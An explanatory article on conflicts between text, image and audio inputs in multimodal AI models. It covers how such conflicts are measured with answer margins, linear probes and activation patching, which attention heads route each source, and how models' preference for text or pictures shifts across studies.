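# Conflicts between text, image and audio as evidence of what an AI model believes

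## What a conflict between modalities is and how it is measured

A multimodal model is an artificial intelligence system that takes in more than one kind of input, or modality, usually text and images and sometimes sound or video. The modalities usually agree. In a modality conflict, two of them support different answers to the same question, as when a photograph of a blue car has the caption "a red car". Researchers create these conflicts because the model's answer shows which input it followed, and measurements inside the model can show what happened to the information from the other input. The larger question is whether anything in the model counts as a belief about the scene in the photograph, or whether the model only produces the words that usually follow that type of question.

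### From a picture to an answer

Most multimodal models are built around a language model, a network trained to predict the next piece of text. The pieces are tokens (words or parts of words), and the network looks up a vector, a long list of numbers, for each one in a table. There is no such table for photographs. Instead, the system usually cuts the picture into patches of equal size, and a separate network, the image encoder, turns each patch into a vector that the language model can take as input (Zhang, Yadav and colleagues, 2024, *Cross-modal Information Flow in Multimodal Large Language Models*). The patch vectors and token vectors then enter the language model as one sequence.

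Audio enters the model in the same way. The smaller models in Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026) split a recording into 40-millisecond chunks and pass them through an audio encoder. The encoder in the *Qwen3.5-Omni Technical Report* (2026) produces 6.25 vectors per second of sound.

The language model passes the sequence through a stack of layers, often a few dozen. Each layer updates the vector at every position, and these intermediate vectors are the model's activations. Components called attention heads move information between positions. The model predicts the next token from the final vector at the last position, called the answer position. It converts this vector into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and then converts the logits into probabilities.

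Zhang and colleagues traced how information from the picture reaches the answer by blocking attention between chosen positions at chosen layers and measuring how much the probability of the right answer fell. In the LLaVA family of open models, the lower layers carried general information about the picture into the positions of the question's words. The middle layers then added information about the objects the question was about, and the upper layers moved the combined information to the last position. The picture and question are therefore already combined by the time the model produces an answer, and the answer doesn't show which of them it came from.

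Some models are built differently. The 12-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model has no encoders and projects raw image patches and raw audio straight into the language model. *Towards Physics of Multimodal Pretraining* (2026) describes a broader move from joining two finished networks toward training on several modalities from the start. In *Architecture-Dependent Fusion Pathways in MLLMs*, Zhu and Wu (2026) compared three models of each type. They found that text representations changed first and visual ones later in the joined models, while visual representations began to change much earlier in the natively multimodal models. The comparison is loose because the two types also differ in their training, but it is a good reason to be wary of results about where a conflict gets settled if they have been found only in LLaVA.

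### Why disagreement is informative

If a photograph and its caption both support "blue" and the model answers "blue", the answer doesn't show whether the model used both, used only the caption, or guessed.

*Beyond Modality Preference* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) measured how the open model Qwen3-VL answers when a picture and a text agree and when they conflict. The model answered correctly 85.4% of the time when given only the picture, and gave the text's answer 87.9% of the time when given only a misleading text. Its accuracy rose to 94.5% with the picture and a matching text, but this doesn't show which of the two influenced it more. When the picture was paired with the misleading text, the model gave the picture's answer in 47.3% of cases and the text's in 42.2%. Three other models gave the text's answer more often than the picture's, one of them by 57% to 30%.

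The runs with a single input, called unimodal baselines, matter as much as the conflict itself. In *Compose and Fuse*, Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026) presented the same simple facts ("Bob is curious") as text, synthetic speech or small diagrams, and used them in reasoning problems that also contained distracting facts. Four models averaged 94.5% when everything came as text, 74.7% as speech and 65.3% as diagrams. If one of these models follows a sentence over a diagram, it may prefer text, or it may just be bad at diagrams.

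### Three kinds of conflict

In the most familiar kind of conflict, two inputs disagree. *Robust Multimodal Large Language Models Against Modality Conflict* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sorts these conflicts by what the text gets wrong: an object (a cat when the picture has only a dog), an attribute (a red apple when it is green) or a relationship (a cat on the table when it is on the floor). This definition compares the contents of the inputs, as a human annotator would. Pan and colleagues define conflict relative to the model: its most probable answer from the picture alone differs from its most probable answer from the text alone. The two definitions differ when a model misreads its input. If the text calls a blue car red and the model also misreads the car in the picture as red, a human would see a conflict, but the model's two answers would match. The model-relative definition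 is better for questions about belief.

Even a real conflict in the input may never surface while the model reasons. Tang, Wang and colleagues (2026) draw this distinction in *Diagnosing Knowledge Conflict in Multimodal Long-Chain Reasoning*. They used a language model to label the written reasoning of three systems and found that the conflict surfaced in 78 to 90% of samples. *Mitigating Modal Imbalance in Multimodal Reasoning* (2025) provides a further control by comparing conflicts across modalities with conflicts within one, such as two contradictory passages of text. A model that handles both equally badly has trouble with contradictions in general.

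An input can also contradict the model's prior, the answer it favours from training alone. Long, Oh and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Language Prior of LVLMs by Contrasting Chain-of-Embedding*, give the example of a green banana. Asked for its colour, a model may answer "yellow" even though no second input suggests it. To establish the prior, experimenters must ask each model the same question without the picture. Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, counted an item as a conflict only if the model favoured the expected answer when it saw no image. Of 500 unusual pictures from one collection, between 391 and 425 qualified, depending on the model. The rest looked like conflicts to the people who made them, but the model had no contrary expectation.

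Finally, a question may presuppose something that the input lacks. Zhang, Zhou and colleagues pair a picture of a dog surfing with the question "What color is the ball?" when the picture has no ball. They class this as an object conflict, but it differs from a false caption because the question gives no evidence about the ball's colour and any colour would be a wrong answer. The model should reject the question instead. In the extreme case, the picture itself is blank or missing.

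### Four measurements on one example

An example adapted from *When Modalities Conflict* (2025) pairs an image of a blue car with the caption "a red car" and the question "What colour is the car?"

The simplest measurement is the answer the model produces. If it is "blue", the model followed the picture. This is what a user sees, so no other measurement can replace it. It is also coarse, because "blue" alone doesn't show whether the model slightly or strongly favoured that colour over the other. Longer answers give more information, and the scoring scheme in *Tri-PvP* (2026) records separately whether a response points out the disagreement, whether it reports each source side by side, and whether it declines to choose or asks which source to trust. The answer also depends on how the test is set up. *Same Semantics, Different Outcome* (2026) found that the preferred modality shifts with the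 dataset, the order of the inputs and the mix of evidence, and concludes that modality preference is better seen as an artefact of the evaluation than as a fixed trait of a model. That conclusion may go too far for some models, but one answer to one prompt is clearly weak evidence of any lasting trait.

The log-odds between the two answers, also called the margin, restore the missing degrees. Suppose the model gives "blue" a probability of 0.8 and "red" 0.2. Then

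$$\ln\frac{P(\text{blue})}{P(\text{red})}=\ln\frac{0.8}{0.2}=\ln 4\approx 1.39.$$

Zero means no preference, and a negative value means that the caption is ahead. When each answer is a single token, the margin equals the difference between their two logits, because the step that turns logits into probabilities divides both by the same number. Independent pieces of evidence also add on this scale. Suppose the picture alone would give odds of 16 to 1 for blue (2.77), the caption alone would give 4 to 1 for red (−1.39), and the model has no prior preference. An ideal reasoner would then arrive at 2.77 − 1.39, or about 1.39, which is odds of 4 to 1 for blue. Experiments are needed to determine whether a network does anything like this addition.

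The margin compares only two answers, so probabilities of 0.08 and 0.02 also give 1.39, although nine tenths of the probability is on other answers. In the surfing dog example, the margin between "green" and "red" would therefore miss what matters. Experimenters also usually measure the margin at the first token, before the model has written anything. When Vankadaru and DuTell checked how much this matters on three LLaVA models, the higher-scoring answer matched the one the model wrote freely in about nine out of ten conflicts.

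A linear probe tests what information a model's activations contain. The experimenter runs the model on many pictures of cars, saves the activations at some layer and position, trains a simple classifier to predict each car's true colour from them, and tests it on new pictures. Suppose the model answers "red" to the blue car, while the probe, applied to the same run, predicts "blue". The colour information from the picture was present at that layer, but the answer contradicted it. This kind of result is suggestive, but it is easy to read too much into it.

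A probe finds information that can be decoded from a model's activations, but the model may not use that information. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (Huang and Chang, 2025) showed this in a small vision network trained to count black shapes. In the last layers, a probe could read the count from the positions of the shapes with over 90% accuracy, yet replacing the activations there did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, the probe recovered little, but replacing the activations flipped the count. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) reports a similar result for a probe that separates true from false statements in a language model. Its method splits activations into many small features. Switching off features that mattered to both the probe and the model's behaviour flipped up to 27% of outputs, against 6% for features that mattered only to the probe and 1%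 for random ones.

A failed probe is weak evidence too, because information can be present in a form that no linear classifier can extract (*A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, 2026).

To find out what the model uses, an experimenter has to intervene in its computation. Activation patching does this by copying activations from one run into another. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in", which a language model completes with "Rome". Copying in activations from "The Louvre is in" and checking for a shift toward "Paris" locates the parts of the model that deal with the landmark. For the car, the experimenter can run the model on the caption alone, save the output of one attention head at the answer position, and insert it into the run that contains both inputs. If the margin falls from 1.39 to 0,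 the substitution has shifted it by 1.39 toward red. Pan and colleagues test every head in this way, once with activations from the caption alone and once with activations from the picture alone. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) recommends measuring the effect by the difference in logits, partly because this also reveals components that push against the right answer.

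Ablation is cruder: it overwrites a component's output with zeros or with its average, to find out what the model loses.

Interventions give causal evidence. Inserting an activation tests whether it is sufficient to produce an effect, and removing it tests whether it is necessary. Suppose two heads each deliver "blue" and either one is enough. Removing one changes nothing, which could be misread as showing that it plays no role. If the answer needs both heads at once, inserting one alone changes nothing. Heimersheim and Nanda also describe backup heads, which are normally inactive but partly compensate when another head is missing. The choice of source run also matters. A caption-only run differs from the conflict run in more than the car's colour because it contains no picture, so copying from a run with a photograph of a red car would be a cleaner test of colour.

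All such results are established only for the prompts that the experimenter tried. Being able to control a model's output also does not mean that we understand how the model produces it. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, make this point about steering, which adds a chosen vector to the activations to push the output one way. They note that successful steering is evidence of causal influence, but that it may work through several features at once or along a pathway that the model does not normally use.

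### Belief, world model and surface prior

A modest sense of "belief" is enough for these measurements. In this sense, a model believes that the car is blue to the extent that some internal state carries this information, changes with the evidence for it, and guides how the model responds to questions that depend on it. Philosophers disagree about whether that is enough to count as belief. A model has a split belief when it represents one thing internally but asserts another in its answer.

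A belief in this sense would normally belong to a latent world model, a representation of the situation that is updated by evidence and guides many answers. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?* (Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2025) defines a world model more strictly. Let $\alpha$ be the camera that turns the street into pixels, $f_1$ the part of the network that turns pixels into activations, and $g$ a simple function, such as a linear probe, that reads information from those activations. The network contains a world model if reading the activations gives the same result as a simple, human-interpretable description $\varphi$ of the street itself, so that $\varphi = g \circ f_1 \circ \alpha$. Good performance alone is not enough, because a program could play perfect tic-tac-toe from a lookup table, and it would be odd to credit it with a model of the game.

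Li and colleagues add conditions to rule out trivial cases, and the blue car example has trouble meeting two of them. A world model is "learned" only if the same simple function could not have read the fact directly from the input. When a car fills the frame, its colour can almost be read from the pixels. A world model is "emergent" only if the output does not already contain the fact, but the answer to a question about the car's colour does contain it. A better experiment would probe for the colour while the model answers a question about something else, such as whether the car matches the garage door. The world model should also be causal, so that changing the representation changes the output in the predicted way. Li and colleagues speculate that, for general-purpose systems, a world model that works only in some contexts may be the most anyone can hope to find.

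The rival explanation is a surface prior, a habitual answer triggered by the question. "What colour is the banana?" triggers "yellow", much as "salt and" triggers "pepper". This differs from using prior knowledge. Anyone looking at a dim photograph of a banana should lean toward yellow, and a good world model would do the same. The two explanations predict different answers when the evidence changes.

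| Change to the evidence | If a world model guides the answer | If a surface prior supplies it |
|---|---|---|
| Degraded (the picture blurs) | The margin drifts toward the prior or the rival input, and related answers drift with it | The margin stays where it was with no picture |
| Strengthened (a sharper or closer view) | The margin moves toward the picture's answer, even against expectation | No change |
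| Reversed (the car is now red) | The margin changes sign, and answers that depend on colour change too | The same answer as before; only a different question shifts it |

Pan and colleagues tried the first of these changes, blurring the pictures in three steps. Qwen3-VL's accuracy with the picture alone fell from 85.4% to 65.1%. When a contradicting text was present, the share of answers that followed the picture fell from 47.3% to 3.2%. A fixed habit could not produce that shift. The pattern looks more like weighing the clearer source against the less clear one, as people do when two senses disagree. But it falls well short of showing a world model, because a shallow association between patches of blue and the word "blue" would also weaken under blur. Such an association would not carry the change over to the garage door, so the related answers are the more informative part of the test.

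If degrading an image barely changes how often a model follows it, the result could easily be mistaken for a strong prior. But the cause may be resizing, since many systems shrink a photograph before encoding it, which removes much of the blur. In three models that Vankadaru and DuTell studied, degrading the full-size image seemed to have almost no effect on whether the model followed the image. When they degraded the image after resizing, the estimated weight of image clarity rose from about zero to about 0.3.

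A network can contain both a representation of its subject and rules of thumb. Li and colleagues point to a network trained on the board game Othello, in which researchers found an internal representation of the board and a collection of brittle rules of thumb that also shaped its predictions.

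## A photograph of a dog captioned as a cat

In 2021, researchers at OpenAI put handwritten labels on common objects to test how the vision model CLIP would classify them. CLIP learned to match pictures with captions. It turns a picture and each candidate description into vectors, then picks the description that fits the picture best. Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, had found single units in CLIP that respond to an idea in several forms. One unit, described in an accompanying OpenAI post, responds to a photograph of a spider, the written word "spider" and the comic-book hero Spider-Man. The researchers used the labels to exploit this overlap. When they put a note reading "iPod" on an apple, CLIP classified the apple as an iPod, The Decoder reported.

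Goh and colleagues then automated the trick by printing a word at eight fixed places on 1,000 photographs. The word "trash" made CLIP classify 95.4% of them as waste containers, although it changed less than 8% of the pixels. "Meow" made it classify 46.5% as Siamese cats. The team compared these errors to the Stroop effect, in which people are slower and less accurate at naming the colour a word is printed in when the word spells a different colour, although CLIP can't slow down and so shows only the errors.

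People who experimented with CLIP soon found that better-worded descriptions made these errors much rarer. Part of the problem was the question, since a list that offers only "apple" and "iPod" has no entry for an apple with a piece of paper on it. The errors are therefore not enough to conclude that CLIP can't tell reading from seeing. Newer models answer in words, so an experimenter can ask them about the object or the writing separately.

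### Asking for one source by name

In *How Do Vision-Language Models Process Conflicting Information Across Modalities?*, Hua, Yun and Pavlick (2025) paired photographs from five standard collections with wrong captions. Four collections (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, ImageNet100 and Pascal VOC) label the main object, and the fifth, CUB-Color, labels birds by their main colour. For each photograph, they picked a wrong label at random and put it into a caption such as "A photo of a cat". They then asked the model either what was in the image or what the caption said, and offered five options that always included both the correct label and the wrong one.

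Each question names one of the two sources and has one right answer. The model has to keep the sources apart and report the one named, but it doesn't have to judge which is more reliable. This makes the test easier to interpret than one in which the model has to guess what the experimenter wants.

Hua and colleagues tested four models of about 7 billion parameters each: LLaVA-1.5, InstructBLIP, Qwen2.5-VL and LLaVA-OneVision. As a baseline, they gave each model only the picture or only the caption. Adding a contradictory second source lowered accuracy for almost every model and collection, and most wrong answers matched the label from the other source. When the caption matched the picture, accuracy usually rose above the baseline. So the models combined the two sources even when the question named only one.

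InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision lost far more accuracy on captions than on pictures. This is surprising at first, because copying a word from a one-line caption is among the easiest tasks for a language model. LLaVA-1.5 had the opposite problem on ImageNet100 and CUB-Color, where captions caused errors about the pictures.

Qwen2.5-VL named the object in the picture 91.7% of the time on Pascal VOC, but only 34.5% on CIFAR-10 and 31.4% on CIFAR-100. On both CIFAR collections it reported the caption correctly more than 98% of the time. CIFAR pictures are only 32 by 32 pixels, so weak visual evidence may be part of the reason. But the model mostly picked the object named in the caption, and if it had simply failed to recognise the objects in the pictures, it could have picked any of the other options.

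### What the activations contain

Hua and colleagues tested three explanations for why a model would answer "cat" when asked about a photograph of a dog captioned "cat".

The simplest explanation is that the model loses one of the labels during processing. To check this, they trained one linear probe to recover the picture's label from the activations and another to recover the caption's label. On Pascal VOC, both probes were highly accurate after the early layers in all four models, whichever source the question asked about. The activations therefore contain both labels, and they must also carry information about which source each label came from. Without that information, each probe could do little better than chance at choosing between "dog" and "cat".

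The model also seems to encode whether the two labels disagree. A third probe, which distinguished matching pairs from mismatched ones, approached an accuracy of 1.0 in the final layers. Its accuracy peaked later than that of the label probes, so the model seems to compare the labels after extracting them.

There is a mathematical reason to take this result seriously. A linear probe can only add up contributions. Suppose the activations simply held the two labels side by side, and the probe gave a score $w$ to each picture label and a score $v$ to each caption label. The total for the two matching pairs would then equal the total for the two mismatched pairs:

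$$(w_{\text{dog}}+v_{\text{dog}})+(w_{\text{cat}}+v_{\text{cat}})=(w_{\text{dog}}+v_{\text{cat}})+(w_{\text{cat}}+v_{\text{dog}}).$$

No threshold could separate the two matching pairs from the two mismatched pairs, so a linear probe can succeed only if the network has already partly compared the image with the caption.

Hua and colleagues also checked whether the probe had only learned particular combinations of labels. They trained it on some classes and tested it on others. In the middle layers, it did about as well on the new classes as on the old ones, with a small drop toward the end of the network. In the early layers, it did very badly on pairs with one familiar and one new label, and tended to classify them as consistent. This is probably because all of those pairs were mismatched, which made the test set quite different from the training set. The probe detects a real signal, but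 it is not a perfectly general detector of disagreement.

*Challenges in Understanding Modality Conflict in Vision-Language Models* reports a similar signal in the intermediate layers of LLaVA-OneVision. It also reports that the attention patterns linked to detecting a conflict diverge from those linked to resolving it at different stages of the network, so a model can detect a conflict and still resolve it badly.

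The third explanation is that one label dominates the activations even though both are present. To test it, Hua and colleagues grouped the activations by similarity, without using any labels, and then checked which labels the groups matched. They scored each match with the V-measure, which runs from 0 (no match) to 1 (each group contains only one label and each label falls into only one group).

Suppose there are two photographs of dogs, one captioned "cat" and the other "car", and two photographs of horses with the same two captions. If the dogs form one group and the horses the other, the V-measure is 1 for the picture labels and 0 for the caption labels. If the inputs captioned "cat" form one group and those captioned "car" the other, the scores are reversed. The score for the source the question asks about, minus the score for the other source, measures which source is more prominent.

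For Qwen2.5-VL on Pascal VOC, this difference was 0.567 when the question was about the picture and 0.502 when it was about the caption, so the activations grouped by whichever one the question was about. On CIFAR-100, they grouped by caption even when the question was about the picture, with a difference of −0.277. Across all 40 combinations of model, collection and question, the difference in the last layer had a correlation of 0.94 with accuracy.

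That correlation is weaker evidence than it looks. The last layer comes directly before the answer, so its activations may group by caption simply because the model is about to give the caption's label. The layer-by-layer results for Qwen2.5-VL are more useful because they show the caption dominating well before that layer on the pictures the model gets wrong.

The probes show that the network has registered a dog in the picture, "cat" in the caption and a mismatch between them, yet it answers "cat" when asked about the picture. This could be a case of split belief. Alternatively, the model may have stored both records correctly and retrieved the wrong one, much as a person who misread "What is in the image?" as a question about the caption would answer "cat" without being confused about the dog. To distinguish these explanations, an experimenter would need to ask further questions that depend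 on the animal in the photograph, such as whether it is likely to bark.

### Heads that change which source wins

Hua and colleagues next looked for the components that control the choice between the labels. They multiplied the output of one attention head at a time by a factor between −10 and 10, where 1 leaves the model unchanged, and recorded which label the model then favoured. They used 100 mismatched pairs from Pascal VOC and asked about both the picture and the caption.

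Some heads pushed the model toward the same source regardless of the question. Turning up an image promotion head made the model name the picture's label more often, even when the question was about the caption, and turning up a caption promotion head had the opposite effect. Other heads, which Hua and colleagues call router heads, pushed the model toward whichever source the question named. Turning down a router head made the model choose between the two labels almost at random.

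They then took one head of each type in Qwen2.5-VL, multiplied its output by 10 and tested it on the other collections. Each cell below gives accuracy on questions about the picture, then accuracy on questions about the caption.

| Collection | Unchanged model | Router head × 10 | Image head × 10 | Caption head × 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pascal VOC | 91.7 / 86.0 | 95.2 / 92.3 | 96.3 / 55.0 | 73.5 / 96.3 |
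| CIFAR-10 | 34.5 / 98.3 | 44.5 / 98.1 | 47.5 / 90.5 | 24.8 / 99.3 |
| CIFAR-100 | 31.4 / 98.4 | 40.6 / 97.5 | 41.5 / 89.0 | 24.5 / 98.8 |
| ImageNet100 | 88.3 / 86.6 | 91.3 / 88.3 | 92.7 / 68.0 | 70.2 / 95.2 |
| CUB-Color | 59.4 / 78.1 | 60.8 / 73.2 | 63.1 / 43.5 | 40.3 / 95.6 |

The promotion heads transferred in the expected direction every time. The router head mostly helped or did little harm, although it lowered performance by 4.9 points on the captions of CUB-Color. So these heads do something more general than recognise the 20 kinds of object in Pascal VOC. But all five collections use the same sort of prompt and a short list of options, so they are a narrow basis for generalising.

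The table also shows that amplifying a single head has a limited effect. Even with the router head at ten times its normal strength, Qwen2.5-VL was wrong about more than half of the CIFAR-10 pictures. Multiplying by 10 also takes the head far outside its usual range, so the experiment shows what the head can do when amplified but is weaker evidence of what it normally contributes. Hua and colleagues chose these heads because amplifying them improved accuracy the most, and they were not always the heads with the clearest pattern across all the factors.

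Amplifying the heads also changed how the activations were grouped. On Pascal VOC, amplifying the caption head cut the V-measure difference for picture questions from 0.567 to 0.174, while accuracy fell from 91.7% to 73.5%. This is better evidence than the correlation because the same intervention changed both grouping and accuracy. It still doesn't show that the grouping causes the answer. On the captions of CUB-Color, amplifying the router head improved the grouping while accuracy fell.

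Pan and colleagues used the activation patching from the previous section to find a more powerful set of heads in newer models. They measured how far each head moved the margin toward the picture's answer when they inserted its picture-only output, and how far it moved the margin toward the text's answer when they inserted its text-only output. The head's score was the smaller of these two effects, so a head with effects of 0.5 and 0.1 would score 0.1. The highest-scoring "arbitration heads" can therefore carry either source's answer.

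Pan and colleagues found these attention heads using ten examples, then changed the attention of the top 30, out of more than 1,000, to favour one source. In Qwen3-VL, favouring the picture raised the share of answers that matched it from 47% to 80%, and favouring the text raised the share that matched the text from 42% to 87%. Changing 30 random heads instead had almost no effect on the share that matched the picture, and changing random heads from the same layers raised it only to 55%. Changing the original 30 heads also worked on three other collections of conflicts, including one with simple coloured shapes and another with everyday photographs.

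This intervention is stronger than the word "favour" suggests. Pan and colleagues added up to 30 to the attention scores of one source and subtracted the same amount from the other, before the step that turns scores into weights. That step is exponential, so for the strongest head the change multiplies the ratio between the two sources by $e^{60}$, or about $10^{26}$. The head then gives the other source practically no weight. The result shows that these 30 heads are an important route by which the two sources reach the answer, but not that they weigh one source against the other, as the word "arbitration" implies.

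Besides attention heads, each layer contains an MLP, which processes each position on its own after the heads have moved information between positions. *Mechanistic Analysis and Inference-Time Control of Modality Conflict in VLMs* (2026) replaced the MLP's output around the layers where the model settles on an answer. This flipped the answer in 73.3% of the cases where a Qwen model had followed the text, but in only 23.4% of such cases for a LLaVA model. The MLP reinforced the text's answer only when a conflicting text had already activated it, so it amplifies the text's influence more than it triggers it. Ortu, Jin and colleagues, in *When Seeing Overrides Knowing*, also found a small set of heads that mediate conflicts between a picture and common knowledge.

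### Whether models favour text or pictures

Hua and colleagues presented their results partly as a correction to an earlier claim. In *Words or Vision*, Deng, Cao and colleagues (2025) tested ten models and concluded that the models have "blind faith in text".

Deng and colleagues asked models questions about photographs, scanned documents, mathematical figures and web pages. For the first three, GPT-4o wrote a description that supported a wrong answer, and the prompt included a warning that the text might contain errors. They counted only cases where a model's answer from the picture alone differed from its answer from the text alone. Among the answers given with both picture and text that matched one of these two, they calculated the share that matched the text-only answer.

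On ordinary photographs paired with misleading text, that share ran from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet to 85.5% for the smallest LLaVA-NeXT model. The misleading text made the weaker models much less accurate. LLaVA-NeXT answered 79.5% of the questions correctly from the picture alone and 28.7% with the misleading text added. Claude Sonnet's accuracy hardly changed. GPT-4o followed the text 27.1% of the time on photographs and 49.0% of the time on mathematical figures.

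"Blind faith" is a fair description of LLaVA-NeXT but not of Claude Sonnet. It needs qualifying even for LLaVA-NeXT, whose share fell from 85.5% to 67.6% as the model grew from 7 to 34 billion parameters. Several models also had much lower figures on the web pages, where the task was to identify a site's brand from a screenshot and the HTML code. Phishing sites can insert a false name into that code. GPT-4o followed the false name in under 1% of cases, but the open model Molmo did so in 60%.

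Much of the apparent contradiction with Hua and colleagues comes from the questions. Deng and colleagues' earlier test included only questions whose right answer was in the picture. A model that always ignored the text could get a perfect score, so the test could not detect over-reliance on pictures. Such a model would fail when asked what a caption says, which is where InstructBLIP and LLaVA-OneVision went wrong.

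Deng and colleagues also proposed an explanation for text dominance. Most multimodal models start from a language model, so their training data contains far more examples with text alone ($N$) than with text and pictures together ($M$). In their analysis, the upper bound on a model's error with multimodal inputs contains a term proportional to $N/(N+M)$, which approaches 1 when $N$ is much larger than $M$. This is a reason to expect more errors on multimodal inputs, but it doesn't determine whether those errors favor text or pictures. InstructBLIP also starts from a language model, and it errs toward pictures.

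The preference is easy to change by training. Fine-tuning LLaVA-NeXT on 1,000 examples, some with misleading text, raised its accuracy with misleading text from 28.7% to 71.3%. Instructions had much less effect, as telling Qwen2-VL to focus on the image instead of the text lowered its average share of text answers from 16.8% to 14.2%.

Difficulty, as well as training, affects whether a model follows the text or the image. *Mixed Signals* (Pezeshkpour, Aminnaseri and Hruschka, 2025) tested models on five kinds of problem, including whether two points in a network are connected and where a polynomial equals zero. The picture showed the original problem, and the text gave a slightly altered version. The percentage of answers that followed the image minus the percentage that followed the text ranged from +56.8 to −85.1, depending on the model and the task.

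The models tended to follow the text on easy problems. For polynomials of degree 1 they mostly solved the written equation, but from degree 2 upward they relied increasingly on the graph. For networks with 32 or more connections, most models followed only the picture. Pezeshkpour and colleagues counted only problems that a model had solved when picture and text agreed, so these shifts don't just reflect an inability to solve the problems. This suggests that a model uses whichever source makes the problem easier. When asked, the stronger models could predict which source would be easier, and their predictions tended to match the source they used.

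This doesn't fully apply to a photograph of a dog captioned as a cat. A polynomial's graph lets a model skip the algebra, but a photograph of a dog saves no work compared with the word "cat". GPT-4o's preference for text or image also varied widely across spatial relations in ordinary pictures. It tended to follow the text for "facing" and "parallel to", and the image for "above" and "beside". Difficulty alone doesn't easily explain these differences, and Pezeshkpour and colleagues suspect that the training data is responsible.

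In *Evaluating and Steering Modality Preferences in Multi-modal LLMs*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2025) built MC², a set of 2,000 conflicts between text and picture, to rule out that models follow text only because they are bad at interpreting pictures. Every model they tested could answer the questions with over 95% accuracy from either source alone. Most of the 20 models still followed the text more often. LLaVA-1.5 followed the picture in only 13.4% of the answers that matched a source. Qwen2.5-VL and InternVL3 followed the picture slightly more often than the text, and larger models in every family followed it more often than smaller ones.

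In November 2026, Pan and colleagues published results for four models on MC² and three other collections. Each cell below gives the percentage of answers that followed the picture, then the percentage that followed the text, before any intervention.

| Model | Coloured shapes (MMCD) | Photographs with long descriptions (MC²) | Photographs with short captions (CLASH) | Riddles with a misleading picture (CorrelationQA) |
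|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 93 / 7 | 47 / 42 | 67 / 28 | 20 / 51 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 7 / 93 | 33 / 55 | 51 / 45 | 22 / 47 |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 98 / 2 | 33 / 55 | 46 / 50 | 18 / 45 |
| InternVL3-8B | 37 / 63 | 30 / 57 | 62 / 33 | 18 / 49 |

No model favours the same source in every column. Qwen2.5-VL comes closest, favouring the text except when the captions are short, when it leans slightly toward the picture. LLaVA-OneVision almost always follows the picture with coloured shapes, but follows the text more often than not with long descriptions. This difference explains how it could look image-biased to Hua and colleagues, whose captions were a few words long. Every model follows the text more on the riddles, as it should, because the text describes one thing (a giraffe, for example) and asks what it is, while the picture shows another (a zebra).

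The same model can favor the picture in one study and the text in another, even when both studies use the same collection. Zhang, Ma and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B two options per question, asked each question twice with the options swapped, and discarded inconsistent answers. On a sample of 100 conflicts from MC², the model followed the picture 56% of the time. Pan and colleagues asked it for a short free answer instead. Of the answers that matched either source, 37% followed the picture.

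Input order also has inconsistent effects. Deng and colleagues found that the model Phi-3.5 followed the text more often when it came before the picture. In *Same Semantics, Different Outcome*, putting the text first often shifted models toward the picture. However, the LLaVA models in that paper favoured text in every condition, so some models can have a stable preference. A Bayesian account, in which a model weighs each source by how reliable it appears, might explain some of the disagreement between studies.

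Pan and colleagues added "Let's think step by step" to a question about coloured shapes with conflicting captions, such as a black star captioned "an image of a green star". The share of answers that followed the picture dropped from 93% to 38% for Qwen3-VL and rose from 7% to 79% for Qwen2.5-VL. These shifts would be hard to explain by the clarity or reliability of the sources, because the added prompt didn't make the stars harder to see or the captions clearer, and it gave neither model a reason to trust one source more.

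## A blurred photograph against a garbled passage

Psychologists studied conflicts between the senses long before anyone built a multimodal model. People rely less on sight when it becomes unreliable, though early work suggested that one sense, usually sight, simply overruled the others. In a cinema, for example, the dialogue seems to come from the actors' lips even when the loudspeaker is at the side of the screen. But when people judge the height of a ridge by sight and touch together, they rely mostly on sight while the view is clear and shift toward touch as the view gets noisier.

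The standard account of this shift is a weighted average. Suppose someone has to say where an event happened, and their repeated estimates have variance $\sigma_V^2$ by eye alone and $\sigma_A^2$ by ear alone. The most precise combined estimate gives sight the weight

$$w_V=\frac{1/\sigma_V^2}{1/\sigma_V^2+1/\sigma_A^2}$$

and gives hearing the rest. If the variance by ear is four times the variance by eye, sight gets a weight of 0.8 and hearing gets 0.2.

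People follow this rule closely but not exactly. Battaglia, Jacobs and Aslin (2003), in *Bayesian integration of visual and auditory signals for spatial localization*, presented ten people with a burst of noise and a visible bump three degrees apart, and scattered some of the bump's dots to make it harder to see. As the bump became harder to see, the weight on sight fell from about 0.8 to about 0.5, but it stayed higher than the rule predicted. Meijer, Veselič and colleagues (2019), in *Integration of audiovisual spatial signals is not consistent with maximum likelihood estimation*, found the same excess weight on sight in 36 people.

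An average weight doesn't show whether people blend sight and hearing or switch between them. Someone who follows sight on 80% of trials and hearing on the rest has the same average weight as someone who blends the two on every trial, giving sight 80% of the weight. But blending makes answers less spread out than they would be with either sense alone, while switching doesn't. Meijer and colleagues found the smaller spread expected from blending. *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception* (Allen and Goldreich, 2026) reports that people also blend cues within touch when they judge a disc's size from its curve against their skin and the distance between their fingers.

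### Uncertainty from one source at a time

To test whether models also weigh their sources by reliability, an experimenter has to vary how hard each source is to use. *When Modalities Conflict* did this with coloured shapes. It made the pictures harder by shrinking the target, partly hiding it behind other shapes or adding more distractors around it. It made the text harder by stating the colour less directly, for example by saying that the square had the colour of a morpho butterfly's wings instead of saying that it was blue.

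The experimenters gave each source to the model alone and measured the entropy of its answer, $H=-\sum_y p(y)\log p(y)$, where $p(y)$ is the probability of each possible next token. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and about 0.69 when two tokens have half each. They then compared the uncertainty from the text, $H_t$, with the uncertainty from the picture, $H_v$:

$$\Delta H=\frac{2(H_t-H_v)}{H_t+H_v}.$$

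If the text alone gives an entropy of 0.5 and the picture alone gives 1.5, the result is −1, so the text is the easier source. In all six models, from the LLaVA and Qwen families, the probability of following the text fell steadily as this number rose.

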